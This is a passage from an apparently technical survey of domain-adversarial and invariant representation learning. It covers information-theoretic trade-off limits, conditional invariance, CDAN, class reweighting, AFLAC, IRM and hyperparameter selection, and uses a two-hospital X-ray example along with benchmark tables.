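| Same output for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Three values, 60% "uncertain" | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three values, 30% "uncertain" | 0.7 | 0.096 |
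| Diagnosis only | 1 | 0.278 |
| Diagnosis and hospital | 1 | 1 |

At 0.7 bits of task information, the straight line gives 0.139 bits of domain information, but these features carry only 0.096. Relaxing strict invariance also helps most at first. Allowing the first 0.096 bits of domain information recovers 0.3 bits about the diagnosis, while recovering the next 0.3 bits requires almost twice as much additional domain information.

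### The exact frontier for regression

For regression, where the task is to predict a number, Zhao, Dan and colleagues use variance instead of information. They measure task information by the variance of the best prediction of Y from Z, and domain information by the variance of the best prediction of D from Z. The environment can be a continuous quantity, such as a camera angle. Zero domain variance is a weaker condition than independence because it requires only that the average of D is the same for every value of Z.

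Let ρ be the correlation between Y and D, and let α be the share of D's variance that Z can predict. For α between 0 and ρ², their limit on the share of Y's variance that Z can predict can be rearranged as

(√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + |ρ|√α)²

In the hospital example, the correlation between diagnosis and hospital is 0.6. The following limits apply to a regression problem with the same correlation.

| Share of D's variance predictable from Z | Largest share of Y's variance predictable from Z |
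|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1% | 73% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 36% | 100% |

Allowing even 1% of the environment's variance raises the limit by nine percentage points. This formula is the exact frontier if the data meet a regularity condition, which the paper proves for Gaussian features and conjectures more broadly. Otherwise it is still an upper limit, but perhaps no representation reaches it.

### How far existing methods lay from the frontier

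Zhao, Dan and colleagues tested four methods on US census records, the same data that Moyer and colleagues used. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the attribute to remove was gender. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much. The adversarial method in this test isn't DANN, because it limits the *Wasserstein distance*, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

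| Representation | Task information (bits) | Domain information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| Linear features | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.068 |
| Theoretical limit, no domain information | 0.628 | 0 |
| Theoretical limit, full task information | 0.80 | 0.037 |

They also give a test that certifies a representation as suboptimal. It compares each shortfall with its value at the opposite end of the frontier:

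I(Z;D)/I(Y;D) + H(Y|Z)/(Δ × H(D)) > 1

The sum is 1 on the straight line between the two calculated points. It is about 5.2 for the adversarial network and about 5.8 for the ordinary network. The test can't show that a representation is optimal, because a better one may exist beyond the line.

These distances overstate how much a better algorithm could gain. The theoretical limits assume that the input determines the label, but a census record doesn't determine a person's income. Even the ordinary network, which had no invariance constraint, obtained only 0.216 of the 0.80 bits. Comparing the two networks better shows how much information about income is lost by enforcing invariance. Adversarial training removed 0.024 bits about gender and lost 0.014 bits about income. The adversarially trained network's features still held 0.068 bits about gender, more than the 0.037 bits that income itself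 carries.

The regression test used 1,823 records of law students to predict undergraduate grades, with gender again as the attribute. Gender explained only about 3% of the variance in grades, so perfect invariance should have barely reduced predictive performance. A perfectly invariant predictor could capture at most 0.040 of the variance, but the neural network captured 0.022 and the adversarial version 0.018. Almost all of the shortfall must come from the data or the training.

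A footnote in the paper describes Δ × H(D) as an additional cost of invariance even when the input doesn't determine the label. That can't always be true, because if the images contained no information about either the diagnosis or the hospital, every representation would already be invariant and the constraint would have no effect.

### The most invariance available at no cost

Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, had earlier asked how much domain information a classifier can remove without losing accuracy. Their argument rests on a chain of inequalities between entropies:

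H(D|Z) ≤ H(Y,D|Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(D|Y,Z) ≤ H(Y|Z) + H(D|Y)

Subtracting both ends from H(D) gives

I(Z;D) ≥ I(Y;D) − H(Y|Z)

If the image X determines the label, a representation with no loss of accuracy has H(Y|Z) = 0. The least domain information it can contain is then

I(Z;D) = I(Y;D)

In the hospital example this is 0.278 bits, the same end of the frontier that Zhao, Dan and colleagues later calculated. Akuzawa and colleagues call it *accuracy-constrained domain invariance* and designed a training algorithm to aim for it.

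The theorem also covers labels that the image doesn't fully determine. Best accuracy then means H(Y|Z) = H(Y|X), and it conflicts with perfect invariance whenever I(Y;D) is greater than H(Y|X). This condition is sufficient for a conflict but not necessary. In the original hospital example, the lung sign and the scanner together leave 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, which is more than the I(Y;D) of 0.278 bits, so the theorem does not establish a conflict. The two goals still conflict, because the lowest training loss requires the scanner trace, which identifies the hospital.

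The right amount of domain information doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Features could carry 0.278 bits about the hospital through a blurred trace of the scanner and contain no evidence from the lungs. The theorem limits how far invariance can go, but accuracy also depends on where the domain information comes from.

### Unavoidable and avoidable costs

With the disease rates at 80% and 20%, no strictly invariant method can have errors that sum to less than 0.6. Any error above this minimum comes from the method, its training or the features it starts from. For example, features that reflect only the diagnosis lose all information about it under strict invariance, so the errors sum to 1 instead of 0.6.

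Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the census records shows both kinds of cost. They trained a network with a domain classifier for gender and varied only the invariance weight. The last column gives the smallest sum of errors that their theorem allows, which is the true difference between the positive rates of men and women, 0.197, minus the predicted difference.

| Invariance weight | Sum of errors for men and women | Difference in predicted positive rates | Smallest sum allowed |
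|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight to 5 made the predictions far more equal and increased the sum of errors by only 0.02. The network was already making more errors than the bound requires, so training could mostly change which people were misclassified. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 0.065 to the sum but barely reduced the difference in positive rates. The bound accounts for only 0.004 of that increase, so most of it was probably avoidable. Zhao and Gordon also prove that matched features bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the best rule is similar for both groups. In the experiment, however, the gap in error rates stayed between 0.106 and 0.116.

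Useful features can also disappear when a method preserves the wrong information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies erasure for users who don't yet know the task, so it aims to keep as much information about the whole input as possible. The paper proves that if Z is independent of D, then

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|D)

Erasure that retains as much information as possible about the image can still be useless for diagnosis. Suppose an image contains only the diagnosis and the hospital, so the limit is H(Y|D) = 0.722 bits. One feature that reaches this limit has one value for the diseased 80% at hospital A and the healthy 80% at hospital B, and another value for the remaining 20% at each hospital. Each value is equally common at both hospitals, but half the patients with either value are diseased, so the feature contains no information about the diagnosis. The three-valued features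 also retain 0.722 bits about the image, but they contain 0.4 bits about the diagnosis.

Existing methods often fall short of even the general limit. In the controlled tests in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, they either revealed a significant amount about the erased attribute or lost all the useful information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* finds that the loss of useful information also depends on the starting features. Its method, which changes the features gradually, preserves more useful information when a more capable model has already separated the attribute from other information. That part of the loss could shrink as pretrained models improve.

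*Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) measures the label information lost inside the network between the features Q of an intermediate layer and the invariant features Z computed from them. The amount lost is I(Q;Y|Z), the information about the label Y that Q adds when Z is already known. The paper shows that such an information gap is a lower bound on how much the source loss rises when training enforces invariance. The gap includes both kinds of cost, so a large value doesn't by itself show that a better method would help.

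### When lower source accuracy is a gain

All these reductions in accuracy are measured in the environments that supply the data, where some of the accuracy may come from spurious features. In the original hospital example, removing the scanner trace from the features lowers training accuracy by five percentage points but raises accuracy at hospital B after the change of equipment by 55. Removing the lung sign as well, as a strict constraint requires, makes the classifier no better than guessing in both places. The two steps raise the training loss by similar amounts, 0.21 and 0.19 bits, so training loss alone can't show which one helps.

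Newer theory separates the two steps. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) studies predictions that are independent of an attribute among people with the same true label. A perfect diagnosis meets this requirement even when disease rates differ, so it avoids the unavoidable loss of 0.6. Xu proves that the requirement can still conflict with accuracy if the ordinary evidence is unrelated to the attribute once the label is known, and every label occurs with every value of the attribute. A classifier that fully meets the requirement can then do no better than one that doesn't use the attribute. The lung sign satisfies both conditions, so the classifier can keep the sign's 0.19 bits about the diagnosis but must give up the further 0.21 bits from knowing the hospital. In this example, the classifier loses only accuracy that would disappear with a new scanner.

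Xu also shows that the best trade-off curve is concave when the classifier may apply one of two rules at random and output which one it used. Each further reduction of the same size in the dependence on the attribute then loses at least as much task information as the one before, so the largest losses come in the last steps towards removing the dependence entirely, as in the frontiers of Zhao, Dan and colleagues.

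Whether lost accuracy was spurious can depend on where the classifier will be used. Akuzawa and colleagues give the example of WISDM, a dataset in which wearable sensors record people's activities and each person is an environment. Some unathletic people avoided jogging and climbing stairs, so knowing the wearer helps to predict the activity. That link may well hold for new users who resemble the old ones. Other activities were added to the study only after the first participants had finished. This also links activity to wearer, but the link is an accident of data collection and does not help to predict what new users will do. Both links add to I(Y;D), so a rule that preserves all of that information preserves both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly restricts domain-adversarial learning to cases where some representation can preserve the label information and discard only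 nuisance information about the domain.

More training environments can make spurious features easier to identify, but each one also adds to the constraint. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyses a penalty, applied to every pair of environments, on what the features reveal about the environment within each class. Each added environment brings new non-negative penalties, so under exact invariance the task information that the features can retain shrinks or stays the same. In an experiment that added environments while keeping the data budget fixed, performance neither rose nor fell consistently. The paper's explanation is that moderate diversity suppresses spurious correlations, while too much also forces out features that the task needs.

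Testing in an environment where label and origin are linked differently can distinguish the two. Zech and colleagues ran such a test in their pneumonia experiment, using balanced training data instead of an invariance constraint. The classifier that scored worst at its own hospitals scored best in Indiana because it had not learned to use the hospital as evidence of pneumonia.

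## Constraints that keep the task information

The lung sign reveals something about the hospital only because hospital A has more diseased patients. *Conditional invariance* allows for this by comparing the environments within each task class:

I(Z;D|Y) = 0

Among patients with the same diagnosis, Z must have the same distribution at every hospital. The lung sign meets this condition because it is equally reliable at both hospitals. The scanner trace violates it because, even when the diagnosis is known, the trace carries 0.72 bits of information about the hospital.

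A perfect diagnosis is the same for every patient in a class, so it also meets the condition, whatever the class proportions are. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove that under this condition, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate of any class in the source. The lung sign is wrong for 25% of patients in each class, so the limit is 0.5, which is also the actual sum.

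Conditional invariance still removes most domain information. The information that Z and Y together carry about D can be split in two ways:

I(Z;D) + I(Y;D|Z) = I(Y;D) + I(Z;D|Y)

If the last term is zero, I(Z;D) can't exceed I(Y;D), which is 0.278 bits for the two hospitals. The features then contain no more information about the hospital than the diagnosis does.

### Giving the domain classifier the label

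To enforce the condition, we can train a separate domain classifier for each class or add the task label to the input of a single one. The earlier bound then becomes

I(Z;D|Y) ≥ H(D|Y) − CE(q)

where q(d|z,y) is the probability that the domain classifier assigns to environment d. A classifier that knows only the diagnosis already reaches a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits. The feature extractor has to stop it from doing better than that, whereas ordinary domain-adversarial training would push it back to 1 bit.

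Conditional invariance requires task labels in every environment, which domain generalisation provides. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) pursues it there. Ya Li and colleagues developed an adversarial method for this setting, conditional invariant adversarial networks, in 2018. In a re-implementation by Akuzawa and colleagues, it beat DANN on two of three sets of rotated digits, by 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, and lost by 0.3 on the third. Any such method compares only images of one class at a time, so the domain classifier has few examples to learn from when there are many classes or when a class is rare in one environment.

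### Predictions in place of labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the target data have no task labels, so a method must use the network's own predictions instead. The best-known method of this kind is the *conditional domain adversarial network* (CDAN), which Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*. Its domain classifier receives the product of every feature with every predicted class probability. If an image has features (2, 1) and the label predictor gives disease a probability of 0.9, the domain classifier receives (1.8, 0.9) for "diseased" and (0.2, 0.1) for "healthy". When the prediction is certain, only the block for the predicted class is nonzero, so the first layer of the domain classifier can treat each class differently. Appending the probabilities to the features instead did not work well in the paper's tests.

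With 256 features and 31 classes, there are 7,936 products of a feature and a class probability. When there are more than 4,096 products, Long and colleagues replace the full set with a smaller one made from fixed random combinations of the features and of the probabilities. On Office-31, the full set gave 87.7% accuracy, and the two random versions gave 87.0% and 86.4%.

"Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation" gives each image a weight of 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted class probabilities in nats. A fully confident prediction gets a weight of 2, and an even split between two classes gets 1.5. The domain classifier therefore relies more on images whose predicted class is probably right. The weighting raised average accuracy on Office-31 from 86.6% to 87.7%.

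CDAN does not, however, enforce conditional invariance. With true labels, the joint information I(Z,Y;D) is the sum of I(Y;D), which training can't change, and I(Z;D|Y), so training can lower the sum only by lowering I(Z;D|Y). But CDAN uses predicted labels, which do change during training. The network can therefore also lower the joint information by predicting the same share of disease at both hospitals, which is wrong when the true shares differ. The predictions are also computed from Z, so they add no information to it. Against the best possible domain classifier, CDAN would therefore impose the same marginal constraint as DANN. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon limit on the summed errors applies to CDAN as well.

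CDAN's advantage must then come from what a limited domain classifier can detect. Long and colleagues designed it for feature distributions with many separate clusters, where an ordinary adversary may match only some of the clusters. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses CDAN for the same reason, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses it to reduce the effect of recording devices.

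Errors in the predictions can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the feature extractor gives diseased patients at hospital B the features of healthy patients at hospital A. The label predictor then classifies them as healthy, so the domain classifier compares them with hospital A's healthy patients and detects no difference. True labels would expose the mismatch. In the tests by Long and colleagues, wrong predictions tended to be uncertain and so received less weight. This weighting does not protect against confident errors.

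### Reweighting the classes before matching

Tachet des Combes and colleagues correct the class proportions first and then match the overall distributions. Each class y gets the weight

w_y = p_target(y) / p_source(y)

and the features must satisfy

p_target(z) = Σ_y w_y p_source(z, y)

If hospital A is the source and hospital B the target, the weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for diseased patients and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for healthy ones. Training multiplies each source image's domain loss by the weight of its class. After weighting, diseased patients make up 20% of hospital A's data, as in hospital B, so diagnostic information in the features no longer helps the domain classifier tell the hospitals apart.

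The target proportions are unknown, but we can estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes in the source and its predictions in the target. For a classifier that follows the lung sign, the equations are

0.60 w_diseased + 0.05 w_healthy = 0.35

0.20 w_diseased + 0.15 w_healthy = 0.65

The coefficients are shares of hospital A's patients. For example, 60% are diseased and classified as diseased, and 5% are healthy but classified as diseased. The right-hand sides are the shares of hospital B's patients classified as diseased and as healthy. Solving the equations gives the correct weights, 0.25 and 4. With small samples, solving them directly is unstable, so the algorithm finds the non-negative weights that fit them best. Every weight starts at 1 and moves halfway to the new estimate after each pass through the data.

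The estimate is reliable only if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both environments. Conditional invariance would guarantee this, but training has not yet achieved it when the estimate is made. Suppose the features match with all weights still at 1, and the classifier makes no errors at hospital A. It then classifies 80% of hospital B's patients as diseased, and solving the equations gives weights of 1 again. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that whenever the source error is zero and the weighted distributions match, the estimate equals the weights already in use, even if they are wrong. In their experiment on digits, the weights moved steadily towards the true values without reaching them.

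Even with correct class weights, matching can pair the wrong classes. If both environments have equal numbers of each class, all the weights are 1, and the feature distributions still match when the features swap the two classes in the target. The match implies conditional invariance if each class occupies a separate region of the feature space and that region is the same in both environments.

To test the method under label shift, the researchers discarded 70% of the source images from half the classes. The table gives average accuracy on transfers between the digit datasets MNIST and USPS, using the true weights.

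| Losses with class weights | DANN, original data | DANN, label shift | CDAN, original data | CDAN, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.2% | 83.2% | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| Task loss | 93.3% | 84.5% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Domain loss | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 93.2% |
| Both | 95.3% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 94.8% |

Almost all of DANN's gain comes from weighting the domain loss, so matching domains with unequal class proportions had caused most of the damage. Estimated weights recovered much of this benefit. On Office-Home with the same kind of label shift, accuracy was 51.3% without adaptation, 51.8% with DANN, 57.6% with estimated weights and 60.9% with the true ones. Each score is the best test accuracy from any pass through the data. Choosing that pass requires target labels and favours DANN, whose accuracy declined later in training.

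### Bounding the density ratio

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, avoid estimating class weights by asking for less than a full match. Their condition is

p_target(z) / p_source(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

With β = 0, the two distributions must be identical. With a larger β, any feature value may be more common in the target than in the source, up to a factor set by β, and it may also be much rarer in the target or absent. The condition is asymmetric because the label predictor needs source examples of everything that occurs in the target, but the target need not contain everything that occurs in the source.

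In their example, the source has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the target has 75% cats. If the features match exactly and the source error is zero, at least 25% of the target predictions are wrong. A perfect classifier makes the feature for "cat" 1.5 times as common in the target, so β = 0.5 is enough to allow a perfect classifier. For the two hospitals, the largest ratio is 4, so β must be at least 3.

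A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target images estimates this ratio. Under the limit, the best such classifier never assigns "target" a probability above (1 + β)/(2 + β), which is 0.6 for the cats and 0.8 for the hospitals. Wu and colleagues replace the usual adversarial loss with losses that are zero whenever the ratio stays within the limit.

The method needs only unlabelled target images, but the user must choose β without knowing the target's class proportions. Too small a β rules out the perfect classifier, while a larger β than necessary weakens the guarantee. The difference in feature frequencies can raise the target error by as much as β times the source error, which is 15 percentage points when β = 3 and the source error is 5%. The bound also fails if some target features never occur in the source, because the ratio of target to source frequency is then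 infinite.

Relaxing the match doesn't rule out wrong pairings, since features that swap two equally common classes satisfy the constraint even at β = 0. Wu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this problem affects every published domain-adversarial method. They prove a bound on the target error by also assuming that the feature extractor changes smoothly with the input and that the data form connected groups with clear gaps between the classes.

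### Aiming the domain classifier at the class proportions

The algorithm that Akuzawa and colleagues designed for domain generalisation, called *AFLAC*, leaves the domain classifier unchanged and gives the feature extractor a different aim. For each training image, it minimises

KL( p(d|y) ‖ q(d|z) )

where q(d|z) is the domain classifier's output and p(d|y) is the share of class y that comes from environment d. For a diseased patient, the domain classifier should output 80% for hospital A and 20% for hospital B, and for a healthy patient the reverse. A confusion loss would aim for 50% in both cases. Training needs task labels in every source environment, to count these shares, but no target data.

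The new penalty, averaged over patients and computed with the best possible domain classifier, ranks the features in the two-hospital example very differently than I(Z;D) does.

| Features kept | Task loss (bits) | I(Z;D) (bits) | AFLAC's penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Lung sign | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Scanner | 0.72 | 1 | Infinite |
| Both | 0.60 | 1 | Infinite |

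The lung sign lowers both the task loss and the penalty, so keeping it is the best choice at any invariance weight. With I(Z;D) as the penalty, discarding the sign was better once the weight exceeded 2.9. The new penalty is also stricter than a limit on domain information. A blurred scanner trace that identifies the hospital correctly 80% of the time carries 0.278 bits about the hospital, as much as the diagnosis does, but its penalty is 0.38 bits, which is worse than keeping nothing. A real domain classifier is never perfect, so the penalty on the scanner is large but finite.

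To measure the effect of the class-dependent target, Akuzawa and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical version whose target is the overall proportions p(d). The table gives average accuracy in environments not used in training.

| Data | ERM | DANN | Aim p(d) | Aim p(d given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits, first set | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
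| WISDM (activities from wearable sensors) | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP (emotions in speech) | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

The class-dependent aim scored between 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than the overall aim on every dataset, with everything else identical. On two of the three sets of rotated digits, the gain was larger for the digits whose frequency varied between environments, as the theory predicts, but on the third it was slightly smaller for those digits. The gain on IEMOCAP depends on one of the ten speakers, for whom the class-dependent aim raised accuracy from 64.7% to 74.3%. Averaged over the other nine speakers, the overall aim was ahead by 0.3 points.

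AFLAC was less sensitive to the invariance weight. DANN or the version with the overall aim did better at some weights, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the weight was too high, and validation on the source environments sometimes selected such a weight. They may have done better at some weights because extra invariance helps in a new environment even when it lowers source accuracy. AFLAC can't gain that extra invariance because it preserves every link between class and environment in the training data.

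### Splitting the features

Another approach keeps the environment-specific information but withholds it from the label predictor. *Domain separation networks*, which Konstantinos Bousmalis and colleagues introduced in 2016, have one feature extractor shared by both environments and a private one for each. A penalty discourages overlap between the shared and private features, and a decoder must reconstruct each image from both. The domain classifier, or another measure of distance, applies only to the shared features, and the label predictor receives only these features. Training needs labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

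The shared features must still satisfy marginal invariance, so under label shift they have the same minimum error as DANN's features. Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they contain the useful information, because the decoder can get it from the private features. If only the private features encode the diagnosis, the label predictor never receives it. *MaxDIRep*, a later method, therefore penalises information in the environment-specific features to force as much as possible into the shared ones.

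Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Preserving Domain Private Representation via Mutual Information Maximization*, use a single set of features. They match the source and target distributions while maximising I(X;Z) for the target images, which they estimate with a variant of MINE. This requires no decoder and discourages the feature extractor from discarding details that occur only in the target. Their method averaged 69.7% on Office-Home, compared with 67.3% for the best of the other methods they tested. They also trained the network to make confident predictions on the target, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from retaining information.

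As with concept erasure, a representation can retain more information about the image without retaining more about the task. Swapping the two classes in the target leaves I(X;Z) unchanged, so this term can't correct a wrong pairing.

### Choosing between marginal and conditional independence

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right independence condition depends on what causes what. They start from an unwanted attribute W, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict whether readers found it helpful. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to W if changing W, and whatever W influences in the input, never changes the prediction:

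f(X(w)) = f(X(w′))

X(w) is the input as it would have been if W had taken the value w. Replacing "Great shoes!" with "Bad shoes!" should not change the predicted helpfulness. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so we can't check this definition directly, but it implies an independence that we can measure.

| Causal direction | Reason that W and Y are linked | Independence implied |
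|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Common cause or selection | f(X) and W are independent given Y |
| The input causes the label | Common cause | f(X) and W are independent |
| The input causes the label | Selection | f(X) and W are independent given Y, if the link is purely spurious |

*Selection* means that whether an example enters the dataset depends on both W and Y. A link is *purely spurious* if, given W, the part of the input that W does not affect contains all of the input's information about the label.

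Disease changes how the lungs look, so the X-ray example belongs in the first row. The scanner is W, and the hospital is the common cause of scanner and diagnosis. The conditional constraint is therefore the right one, and it keeps the lung sign.

With helpfulness, the text instead influences the label, because readers judge a review after reading it. Suppose detail and sentiment are independent across all reviews, but book buyers write more positive reviews and give more "helpful" votes. Among reviews with many votes, those with little detail are then more likely to be about books, and therefore positive. Conditioning on the label links detail to sentiment, so the conditional constraint would penalise detail, which is a useful feature.

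Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty on its predictions, applied either over all examples (the marginal penalty) or within each class (the conditional penalty). In one test, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to a random attribute linked to the star rating. The rating causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. At best, it reduced the share of predictions that changed with the marks to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty could also make the predictions insensitive to the marks, but in-domain accuracy became very low.

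The wrong penalty did more harm on natural text. The task was to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", again a label that influences the text, with sentiment as the unwanted attribute. The marginal penalty made the predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives than without any penalty. For predicting helpfulness, a label caused by the text, the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed. In classifying how two sentences relate, where negation words often accompany contradictions, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and the marginal penalty did not improve it.

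These independence conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and choosing between them requires knowing the causal structure. An attribute is also different from an environment. Veitch and colleagues show that if the label causes the input and environments differ only in the distribution of the common cause, the conditional constraint on D follows too, but they call this agreement essentially a coincidence. Their guarantee for new environments assumes that class proportions stay the same, so it would not cover the original hospital example, where half the training patients but only 20% of hospital B's patients have the disease.

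### Requiring the same predictor instead of the same features

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses no domain classifier. It allows the features to be distributed differently in each environment, but a single label predictor must be the best possible one in all of them. With cross-entropy loss and a flexible label predictor, this means that the label probabilities given Z are the same everywhere:

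I(Y;D|Z) = 0

This is the second term in the earlier equation for the joint information. The three constraints judge the features from the two hospitals differently.

| Features | Marginal: I(Z;D) | Conditional: I(Z;D given Y) | IRM: I(Y;D given Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sign | 0.07 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Scanner | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

IRM rejects the lung sign because a patient with the sign has a 92% chance of disease at hospital A and a 43% chance at hospital B. It accepts the scanner because each scanner is used at only one hospital, so no other hospital can show a different disease rate for it. Since IRM also accepts the two features together, it would choose the same classifier as ordinary training. IRM needs task labels in several environments, and it can reject a spurious feature only if that feature occurs in more than one of them and its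 relationship to the label differs between them.

Solving the exact problem is impractical, so most applications use an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise over f: Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

R_e is the loss in environment e, f outputs a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and w is a number that rescales the score. If rescaling would lower the loss in one environment, the derivative for that environment is not zero, and f is not the best predictor there.

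Suppose a spurious word agrees with the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in another. A model trained on the pooled data learns to give the label indicated by the word a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a score of ±ln 4 = ±1.39. The derivatives for the two environments are 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.14 and 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.14, so the word incurs a penalty. A feature that agrees with the label in 80% of the examples in both environments has the same pooled accuracy and no penalty.

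Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues review the mixed record of IRM in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026). On large benchmarks, IRM showed no consistent advantage over ERM. In one study of how sentences relate, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias. Very flexible networks may also satisfy IRM's penalty without generalising better.

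Grunenwald and colleagues ran their own experiments in constructed environments. In each of three datasets, they inserted or selected spurious text features in three ways: as a result of the label, through a common cause and through selection. In all nine combinations, the feature predicted the label with different strength in the two training environments and was misleading in the test. IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points on data like the training data and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points on the test. The largest gain, from 14.7% to 72.8%, was in a task where the label causes the text. They had kept the class proportions equal, and they note that label shift would limit IRM in such tasks. When the two training environments were identical, IRM could no longer detect the spurious feature, but even a small difference between them was often enough for IRM to help.

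Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The profession appeared with its typical gender in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the link was reversed in the test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

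IRM helped much less when the pretrained network already associated the spurious feature with meaning. In that test, the researchers added the name Morgan Freeman mostly to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly to negative ones.

| Method | Overall test accuracy | Average drop when the name misleads |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

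The stronger penalty made the classifier less sensitive to the names but also lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9-point drop averages positive and negative reviews, whose changes partly cancel, so it understates the remaining effect of the names. All these experiments trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, so they do not show whether IRM would work as well when the whole network is trained.

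## How the method performs on benchmarks

A benchmark score for domain-adversarial training depends partly on how the researchers chose the invariance weight λ. The best λ gives the highest accuracy in the target, but a real target has no task labels to measure accuracy with. Some benchmarks allow a few target labels for choosing λ and others allow none, so the same method can rank above or below ERM.

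### Choosing λ without target labels

In the original DANN experiments on product reviews, the researchers chose λ by reverse validation, which needs no target labels. For each candidate value, they trained one DANN from source to target, then a second from target to source, using the first DANN's predictions as labels for the target reviews. They kept the value that gave the second DANN the fewest errors on a held-out 10% of the source reviews. A λ that is far too high does badly in this test because the first DANN's predictions are no better than guesses, so the second is trained on meaningless labels.

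The test can miss a wrong pairing of classes. Suppose the first training gives diseased patients at hospital B the features of healthy patients at hospital A, and healthy patients at B the features of diseased patients at A. Every predicted label at hospital B is then wrong. If the second training pairs the groups in the same way, it reverses the labels again, and every patient at hospital A gets the right diagnosis. The reverse validation error is zero even though the target error is 100%. The researchers improved accuracy by starting the second network from the weights of the first, but this probably also makes both networks more likely to pair the classes in the same way.

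### Three selection rules

Domain generalisation provides no target data, so reverse validation is impossible. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three other rules in *DomainBed*, their software for testing domain generalisation algorithms. The last column of the table gives ERM's average accuracy over seven image datasets under each rule.

| Rule | Labels used to choose the settings | Assumption | ERM |
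|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Held-out images from all the training environments | The target resembles the training environments | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training environment in turn, after training on the others | Training and target environments come from the same population of environments | 63.8% |
| Oracle | Images from the target | Target labels are available | 68.9% |

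ERM's score on the same datasets varies by five percentage points depending on the selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete. They do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they limited it to 20 settings per algorithm, without early stopping.

The two-hospital example shows what these rules do to λ. The three candidate values come from the earlier table of weights.

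| λ | Features kept | Accuracy on new images from both hospitals | Accuracy at hospital B, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lung sign and scanner | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | Lung sign | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | Neither | 50% | 50% |

Training-domain validation selects λ = 0.1, and the adversarial method then does no better than ERM in the target domain. Oracle selection gives λ = 1, and the method then beats ERM by 55 points. Leave-one-domain-out validation can't be used to choose λ here, because holding out one of the two hospitals leaves a single training environment and a domain classifier needs at least two. An adversarial method therefore needs at least three training environments to use this rule.

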